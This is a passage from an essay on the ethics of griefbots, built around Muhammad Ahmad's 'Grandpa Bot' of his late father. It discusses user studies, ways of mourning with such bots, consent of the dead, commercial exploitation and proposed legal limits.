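The hands-on study by Manning and colleagues at least included people regardless of what they thought of the bot afterwards. It came from the research group of Jed Brubaker, co-author of *Generative Ghosts*. CU Boulder's *The Age of AI Ghosts* reports that he and his students had begun testing their own AI ghosts, and that he did not yet know whether using one could become unhealthy.

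Most participants were positive. After talking to the first-person bot, one woman said she was getting the closure she had badly needed. Another preferred the bot that spoke about the dead person, because the first-person one was "almost too real". Participants who worried about dependence were usually worried for someone else. One woman found the conversation cathartic but feared for her brother, who was still asking months after the death, "How could she do this to me?" She thought he might become addicted to looking for an answer, because no answer would be enough.

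Another participant suggested that the more attached someone was to the dead person, the better the first-person bot would work and the riskier it would be. If so, the people a griefbot comforts most are also the most likely to have trouble giving it up. A single session can't test this. Only two of the sixteen participants had lost the person within the past year, so the group wasn't typical of the newly bereaved. The feeling of closure one woman described on the day is worth something, but nobody knows whether she still felt it a month later.

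People who have not used a griefbot also expect it to help. Participants in the interview study *Exploring public perceptions of artificial intelligence in bereavement support* predicted comfort after a sudden death and less fear of dying. These expectations may explain why people try griefbots, but they aren't evidence that griefbots work.

### Two ways of using the same bot

The same software may help one mourner and harm another partly because they use it differently. In *Thanabots, fantasy, and the ethics of mourning*, Hurtado Hurtado and Glynos (2026) describe two patterns of use. Some users avoid the loss by trying to repeat the old relationship as it was, which Hurtado Hurtado and Glynos call reifying it. Others examine the relationship, find out what the dead person meant to them, and let the bond change.

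Their example of reflective mourning is Eugenia Kuyda, who said writing to Mazurenko's bot was like putting a message in a bottle, and that it answered many of her questions about who he had been. For the other pattern, they cite Seakoo Wu, a Chinese father who made an audio-visual bot of his dead son. Wu said that once the technology develops, the concept of losing loved ones may no longer exist.

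Hurtado Hurtado and Glynos, who work in a psychoanalytic tradition, argue that users are usually drawn in by something less than a complete likeness. A voice or a pet name may be enough if it carries what the dead person meant to the user. This fits the experience of Ahmad, who was taken in by a few lines about forgiveness on a plain text screen. It also suggests that keeping a bot crude will not by itself keep users safe.

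Their material is ten press reports about users and fifteen interviews with people who imagined using a griefbot in 2040. They offer it as illustration, not as a test. They base their label for Wu, a bereaved father, on a few sentences he said to a news agency, and he might have spoken differently on another day. They also say that people move between the two patterns, so the distinction is better for describing ways of using a bot than for sorting users.

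It also leaves open how long a healthy mourner may go on using a griefbot. Hurtado Hurtado and Glynos associate successful mourning with some detachment, eventually from the bot as well. Krueger and Osler expect some people to put the bot aside and others to keep it for years, and they see no problem with either. The continuing-bonds view seems more plausible here, since people keep visiting graves for decades without anyone thinking them ill. But unlike a grave, a bot replies, and consulting one before every decision is different from visiting a cemetery.

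Hurtado Hurtado and Glynos think that design and family both affect which pattern develops. One of their interviewees wanted a cartoonish avatar to remind him that it wasn't the person, and Ahmad's "insufficient data" reply serves the same purpose. As an example of family influence, they cite Yu Jialin, the engineer who simulated his grandfather. His relatives had tried to protect his grandmother by never mentioning her husband. Yu thought she might need something like his videos because of this silence, and she thanked him for them. This is some argument for showing Grandpa Bot to Ahmad's mother, who also hides her grief to spare her family, though Yu's grandmother had agreed to the project beforehand.

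### Why bother with the living

Ahmad's larger fear is what happens when nearly everyone has a griefbot. He had already raised it in the 2016 essay that made the case for building them. "Why bother with the living", he asked, if the dead can offer comfort and a personality tailored to our whims? He also imagined people keeping up a grudge against a bot after the real opponent had died, or putting off a reconciliation until then so they could have it with a more pleasant version of the person.

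A few years later he asked AI and Faith to picture a world thirty years in the future in which almost everyone has a simulated version of a dead relative. As the bots became more common and acquired bodies, people might spend more time with them and neglect the living. He said this called into question the original premise of simulating the dead, and that society would have to weigh it against the help the bots might give the bereaved. By the time of the library talk, his "biggest worry" was addiction, and he drew a comparison with social media.

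In the UW Bothell interview, he extends the warning to artificial friends and romantic partners. He says human relationships take time and effort because people are "messy and not always agreeable". Bots offer lonely people connection without that effort, and he fears that users will gradually stop making it for other people.

This seems more convincing for invented companions than for griefbots, because a faithful simulation of a difficult man would also be difficult unless someone edited it. But even a faithful bot, which will quarrel with its user if its data leads it to, never needs anything, such as a lift to the hospital. Looking after people is a large part of what the living ask of one another.

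Some of Li and Lan's interviewees turned to a griefbot after living people had failed to listen, so the neglect came before the bot. The bot may still have made things worse by making their friends feel less need to listen. Hurtado Hurtado and Glynos recount that the journalist Lottie Hayton made bots of both her parents and was briefly moved to hear her father's voice, then grew depressed at having spent so long on "such a feeble approximation of Dad". She gave up the bots and put her effort into her friends, though she might not have done so if the imitation had been better.

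None of these cases can show what would happen if griefbots became as common as photographs. Ahmad says the effects depend on how much time a person spends with one. When UW Bothell asked whether he was saving material for a future bot of himself, he said he had decided against it for now and would rather spend the time with his children.

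## Consent, commerce and the limits proposed

Ahmad can decide whether to leave material for a bot, but his father probably never had that choice. His father let him record long conversations. UW Bothell reports that Ahmad wasn't thinking of a bot when he made the recordings, and he finished the first version of the bot in 2016, three years after his father died. Ahmad doesn't seem to have said publicly whether his father agreed to a simulation, or would have.

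A person might readily agree to be recorded but not want a program to make up new sentences for them. They might accept the program as long as only their family used it, or accept a family bot but object to a company charging for it.

Hollanek and Nowaczyk-Basińska (2024), in *Griefbots, Deadbots, Postmortem Avatars*, describe three groups whose agreement might matter. The data donor is the person whose messages and recordings are used to make the bot, even if that person never agreed to give them. The data recipient holds that material after the donor's death, and the service interactant talks to the bot. For Grandpa Bot, the donor is Ahmad's father, the recipient is Ahmad, and the interactants are mainly Ahmad's daughters.

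It is hard to say what audience Ahmad's father would have wanted. In the Love and Radio episode, Ahmad asks the bot about the partition of India, and it tells him that a cousin in Delhi and her husband died in the violence. When he asks why, it answers briefly and says, "Let's talk about something else." A man might tell his adult son about this but not a small granddaughter. Strangers also heard the exchange on the podcast, apparently with a voice-over performer reading the bot's lines. Sale hasn't been an issue because Ahmad doesn't run Grandpa Bot as a business.

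*The Making of Digital Ghosts* argues that someone may not mind relatives reading their diary after their death and still object to an AI using it to generate new statements in their name. This is a reasonable answer to the point that families have always passed on letters and stories without asking the dead. If that distinction holds, different parts of Grandpa Bot need different amounts of permission. The Friday advice about forgiveness, which the bot repeats from its data, needs less than the remark about America being a sweet prison, if the program composed that remark.

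Ahmad has recently begun to discuss the problem in similar terms. The announcement of his UC Davis talk lists consent, authority and responsibility among the questions that chatbots raise. He argues there that a chatbot's apparent intimacy or authority comes from people's decisions about who may speak, under what constraints, and who answers for it, and is not a property of the system.

Besides Grandpa Bot, the talk draws on two bots that Ahmad made with living collaborators, who could presumably object to a bad answer. He made Rabbi Bot with a religious authority, and the other with the novelist Joan Slonczewski, extending a character from her book *Minds in Transit*. With Grandpa Bot, Ahmad decides what the simulation of his father may say and is responsible for the result. He is easier to identify than the people responsible for many services, but nobody is in a position to overrule him.

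### Guessing what someone would have wanted

Ahmad, a researcher at Harborview Medical Center in Seattle, also studies the related idea of AI surrogates. These proposed systems would inform medical decisions by predicting what an incapacitated patient would want. Belanger (2025), in *Should an AI copy of you help decide if you live*, reported that no hospital had yet deployed one and that Ahmad was working to change that. But Ahmad (2025), in *Algorithmic Fairness in AI Surrogates for End-of-Life Decision-Making*, argues that the usual measures of algorithmic fairness are insufficient for decisions that are relational, existential and culturally diverse.

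In *Should AI Speak for the Dying?* (March 2025), he makes the more basic objection that people change after their data is recorded. For example, someone who wrote at fifty that they would never accept a ventilator might feel differently at seventy, and a model trained on the earlier statement would have no way to detect the change.

This also makes it harder to infer a dead person's consent. Everything Ahmad's father wrote or said dates from 2013 or earlier, before Grandpa Bot or most other griefbots existed. His father ran a book agency that imported technical books, which is how Ahmad first came across AI, but an interest in such books is little evidence that he would have wanted a program to imitate him. Even if he had once said he hated the idea, he might have changed his mind after meeting his granddaughters. Asking Grandpa Bot would not help either, because Ahmad chose its data and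 prunes its answers.

The two cases differ in urgency and stakes. Doctors must decide soon how to treat an unconscious patient, and a poor guess may be better than none. According to *AI, Brain Death Detection, and Islamic Law* (2026), supporters of AI surrogates argue that human surrogates identify patients' preferences at a rate close to chance. Nobody has to build a griefbot by a deadline, so uncertainty about consent is a stronger reason to wait. But a wrong guess about consent to a griefbot doesn't result in a death.

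*AI, Brain Death Detection, and Islamic Law* also questions whether the patient's preference should decide the matter. On its account of Islamic end-of-life care, a guardian asks what Islamic law requires and what serves the patient's welfare, which no model trained on preferences can determine. The argument is about medicine, but if something like it applied to griefbots in a Muslim family such as Ahmad's, whether his father would have agreed to the bot would matter less than whether making it treats him rightly.

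### A dead man addresses the court

In May 2025 an Arizona court sentenced the killer of Christopher Pelkey, who died in a road-rage incident. At the sentencing, Pelkey's family showed a video in which an AI likeness with his face and voice spoke forgiving words, written by his sister, to the defendant. According to The Yale Review's *When AI Speaks for the Dead*, the judge called the result "genuine".

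The video is a hard case for consent, though it was not a griefbot because nobody could converse with it. Pelkey could not have agreed to this use. His family agreed and wanted him to speak for himself, which is a sympathetic wish. But his sister could have told the court in her own voice what she believed he would say. The likeness added authority but no information about him. As one would expect from Ahmad's UC Davis argument, that authority came from the family's decision to make the video and the court's decision to admit it.

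*The Making of Digital Ghosts* rejects this use because the likeness may not be faithful to Pelkey. Dying might have changed how he saw the world, and no dataset could include that experience. This is the most extreme form of Ahmad's point that people change. The objection seems too strong as a general test, because it would count against almost any griefbot of someone who knew they were dying. It is more persuasive when limited to courtrooms, where a person's liberty may depend on the likeness being accurate.

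Prior consent wouldn't have solved the problem either. Even if Pelkey had signed a form years earlier allowing his family to use his face and voice, his sister would still have written the words of forgiveness. Grandpa Bot also talks about forgiveness, but Ahmad's father actually gave that advice every week.

### Who gets paid

The columnist covering Ahmad's library talk for The Chronicle asked whether he had thought of turning his bot into a business. Ahmad suggested it would be better as a nonprofit. He has also criticised selling companionship by subscription. This is a change of emphasis from his 2016 essay, in which a "digital bereavement company" supplies the simulated spouse at breakfast and he doesn't discuss how the company makes money.

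Companies already sell several versions of this. *The Many Faces of Indeterminacy in Interactive Deadbots* describes HereAfter AI, which charges people a subscription to record their life stories and then lets relatives question an avatar that retrieves the recordings. In China, start-ups have offered a moving, speaking avatar made from a photograph for as little as ¥20, about three dollars. Custom video avatars cost thousands of dollars, according to *The Making of Digital Ghosts*.

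General-purpose tools can also be used to imitate the dead. The Express Tribune describes Dos Santos, a man in Edinburgh whose father sent him a voice note from his hospital bed. After his father died, Dos Santos paid the voice-generation company ElevenLabs $22 a month to create new messages in his father's voice from the note. His father had agreed to leave the note, but Dos Santos, like Ahmad, has to guess whether his father would have agreed to being imitated.

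Nora Freya Lindemann (2022) explains in *The Ethics of ‘Deathbots’* that charging mourners every month is different from charging for music or films, because a user who feels that the bot keeps them in touch with the dead person can't easily cancel. The company can therefore raise the price. It can also learn which conversations keep the user talking longest. Lindemann imagines a bot of a dead grandmother sending her granddaughter a link to a T-shirt and saying it would look gorgeous on her.

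Hollanek and Nowaczyk-Basińska describe a similar fictional case. A woman called Bianca uses a service called MaNana, uploading texts and voice messages from her grandmother Laura, who died seven years earlier. She can't afford the fifty euros a month, so she accepts the free version with advertisements. At first she is impressed that the bot reproduces Laura's accent and usual typing errors. But one evening, while she is making carbonara from Laura's recipe, it advises her to order some from a delivery company instead. Bianca feels she has disrespected her grandmother and wants to say goodbye properly, but MaNana only lets users delete their accounts, not the bots.

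The harm here is that Laura has become a salesperson without anyone asking her. Bianca is no longer grieving, so it doesn't set back her mourning. Bianca's good intentions don't prevent the harm, and even if Laura had agreed to a bot, she would hardly have agreed to that advertisement.

A nonprofit would have less reason to use griefbots for advertising, but it could still close. It would also have to pay for computing and staff, and Ahmad hasn't said how.

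Character.AI, a service where people talk to invented or imitated characters, is a recent example of what may follow. Orato's *Father uses artificial intelligence (AI) to talk to his dead son* (2024) describes how David Burchkartd, an Argentine scientist, used Character.AI to build a bot of his son Brian, who had died in a traffic accident. He began by typing, "Hi, son, it's Dad. I miss you." The company announced bankruptcy in October 2026, as Futurism reported in *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy*. TechSpot's *42 state attorneys general move to block Character.AI's sale of user chats* (November 2026) covered the objections that followed.

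In early December a buyer won the platform at auction with a bid of over $32 million, subject to court approval. In its announcement, *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (December 2026), the company promises that the service will keep running. User data will go to the buyer, except for the accounts and data of users under 18.

It isn't clear whether Burchkartd's bot still existed by then. If it did, his messages to his dead son and whatever he had entered about Brian could go to a company he never chose. The exception for minors depends on the account holder's age and doesn't protect the people the bots imitate. Even so, this is a fairly good outcome, because without a buyer Burchkartd might have lost the bot altogether.

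### What others would require

Lindemann suggests exploring whether griefbots should count as medical devices for treating prolonged grief disorder, in which severe grief does not ease with time. Makers would have to show in trials that their bots help such patients and do no harm. Only people with the diagnosis could use the bots, under psychological or psychiatric supervision, so the newly bereaved would not have access.

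Lindemann's evidence that griefbots might help is the case of one South Korean mother who met an avatar of her dead daughter in virtual reality and afterwards felt she had finally said goodbye. *Postmortem avatars in grief therapy* identifies her as Jang Ji-Sung, whose daughter Na-yeon had died of cancer at seven. Lindemann acknowledges that this was a single scripted meeting, quite unlike having a bot on one's phone.

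The medical-device proposal works well for regulating a company that sells griefbots to new widows, but it fits Ahmad's family poorly. His daughters have no grief disorder, and he did not build the bot as a treatment. A strict version of the rule would bar them from using the bot, and a looser one would not count it as a medical device. Hollanek and Nowaczyk-Basińska make roughly this objection when they call the proposal too narrow and too restrictive.

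They prefer a set of duties for providers. Both donor and interactant should consent. Providers should make clear that the user is talking to software and explain the risks before the first conversation. They should admit only adults and offer a dignified way to retire a bot, including automatic retirement after a long period without use. They do not propose banning bots made without the donor's consent, partly because a company could rarely verify that consent. Instead, the service would prompt the uploader to consider the donor's wishes, for instance by asking whether the two ever discussed how the donor wanted to be remembered.

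That would have been a good question for Ahmad, though a determined user can click past it. Requiring the interactant's consent is less obvious and probably more useful. In another of their scenarios, a dying man secretly makes a bot of himself and prepays for twenty years. His son ignores it and gets a barrage of emails, while his daughter finds the conversations exhausting. She asks the company to switch the bot off, but the company refuses because her father was the customer.

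Grandpa Bot does not meet this requirement either. Ahmad's elder daughter was two when he began typing her questions, too young to consent to much. Hollanek and Nowaczyk-Basińska cite Ahmad's 2016 work when they note how little has been written about children grieving with AI, and they conclude that children should not use griefbots until more is known. Nowaczyk-Basińska repeats this in Scientific American's *AI Offers Digital Immortality for Deceased Loved Ones*. In the same interview, though, she thinks the bots could do good as interactive archives, and she readily agrees when the host suggests asking a great-grandmother about her childhood as a kind of family history. Ahmad built something very close to that, so by her standards the bot's purpose is good, but children should not be using it.

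*The Making of Digital Ghosts* is stricter about the donor. An acceptable bot must begin with the person's informed decision while alive, much like a will. It should use only data they provided for the purpose, stay private, belong to the family or estate rather than a company, and preserve the person without inventing anything. Grandpa Bot does well on privacy and family control but fails the first condition, and no later improvement can fix that. The consent condition is sensible for people who are still alive and can be asked, but it seems too harsh if it means Ahmad should delete the bot.

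Shi and DiFranzo (2026), in *Beloved Afterlives*, argue that even full consent covers only the creation of a bot. They discuss Michael Bommer, who was terminally ill when he worked with the company Eternos on a voice bot of himself. He recorded 300 phrases and spoke publicly about the project, so his consent was clear. But the bot's future depends on his wife, who was unsure she would use it, and on a company whose models may change. He couldn't approve in advance what a later model would say in his voice.

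Shi and DiFranzo also examined the public pages of 93 services, 53 of which concerned dead people. Visitors to those 53 could easily find out how to make a bot, but 51 of the services gave little or no clear information about consent or authority, 49 about how to object, and 45 about deletion or export. One person did most of the coding, mainly from English-language pages, and Shi and DiFranzo did not open accounts, so some companies may have better procedures than they advertise.

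Their remedy would give affected people standing to object, but not an individual veto. A provider would have to hear the complaint, keep the disputed material, say who authorized the bot and explain its decision. The people affected include the living. Index on Censorship's *Do the dead have free expression?* (2025) asks what happens if the dead speak ill of *you*, and a bot trained on private messages could easily repeat an unkind opinion of a relative.

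This is the most useful proposal for a family like Ahmad's, because it doesn't depend on reconstructing his father's wishes. Ahmad's mother and siblings appear in the same memories and perhaps the same recordings. They could ask him to remove a story or stop the bot from talking about them, and he could agree without taking the bot down. They would have to see the bot first, though, and Ahmad was slow to show it to them.

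### What the law covers, and where Ahmad stands

Post-mortem privacy is the idea that a person's control over personal information should in some form continue after death. The legal scholar Edina Harbinja defines it as a right to control what happens to one's reputation, dignity, secrets and memory. She and her colleagues have proposed an enforceable "do not bot me" clause, which would help people who know about griefbots and object to them. It could not have helped Ahmad's father, who died in 2013 and had presumably never heard of griefbots.

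Existing law offers much less. The EU's main data protection law, the GDPR, excludes the dead. California's AB 1836, a 2024 law, covers only digital replicas of a dead person's voice or likeness in films, other audiovisual works and sound recordings. It protects people whose identity had commercial value, such as actors and singers, and the rights holder gives permission. It does not cover a private text bot of a Pakistani book importer.

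So far, suppliers' terms of use have sometimes had more effect than legislation. Project December had to suspend its service temporarily after OpenAI cut off its access to the GPT-3 language model. By 2023, OpenAI's rules required any bot simulating a real person, except a historical public figure, to have that person's consent or a clear label such as "simulated". Project December then continued with its own technology.

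Ahmad openly endorses only a few limits. He wants griefbot services to be nonprofits, he thinks simulations should not take precedence over the living, and he is reluctant to give young children an embodied version. He also thinks someone must be accountable for what a bot says, though he has not said how a relative could enforce that.

Ahmad observes other limits without proposing them as rules. The "insufficient data" reply serves as disclosure, and pruning serves as quality control. He also leaves out what his father wouldn't have known. He told FOX 13 Seattle that he has been trying to add a voice, so its absence is not one of these limits.

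Ahmad's practice goes against the proposed age limits, and he considers the result a success. He doesn't seem to have addressed whether a donor must agree beforehand, whether relatives may demand changes, whether griefbots need medical testing, or what should happen to Grandpa Bot when he can no longer maintain it. His daughters would probably inherit the recordings and the program, and they would have to decide whether to keep it running without having known their grandfather or having any record of what he wanted.
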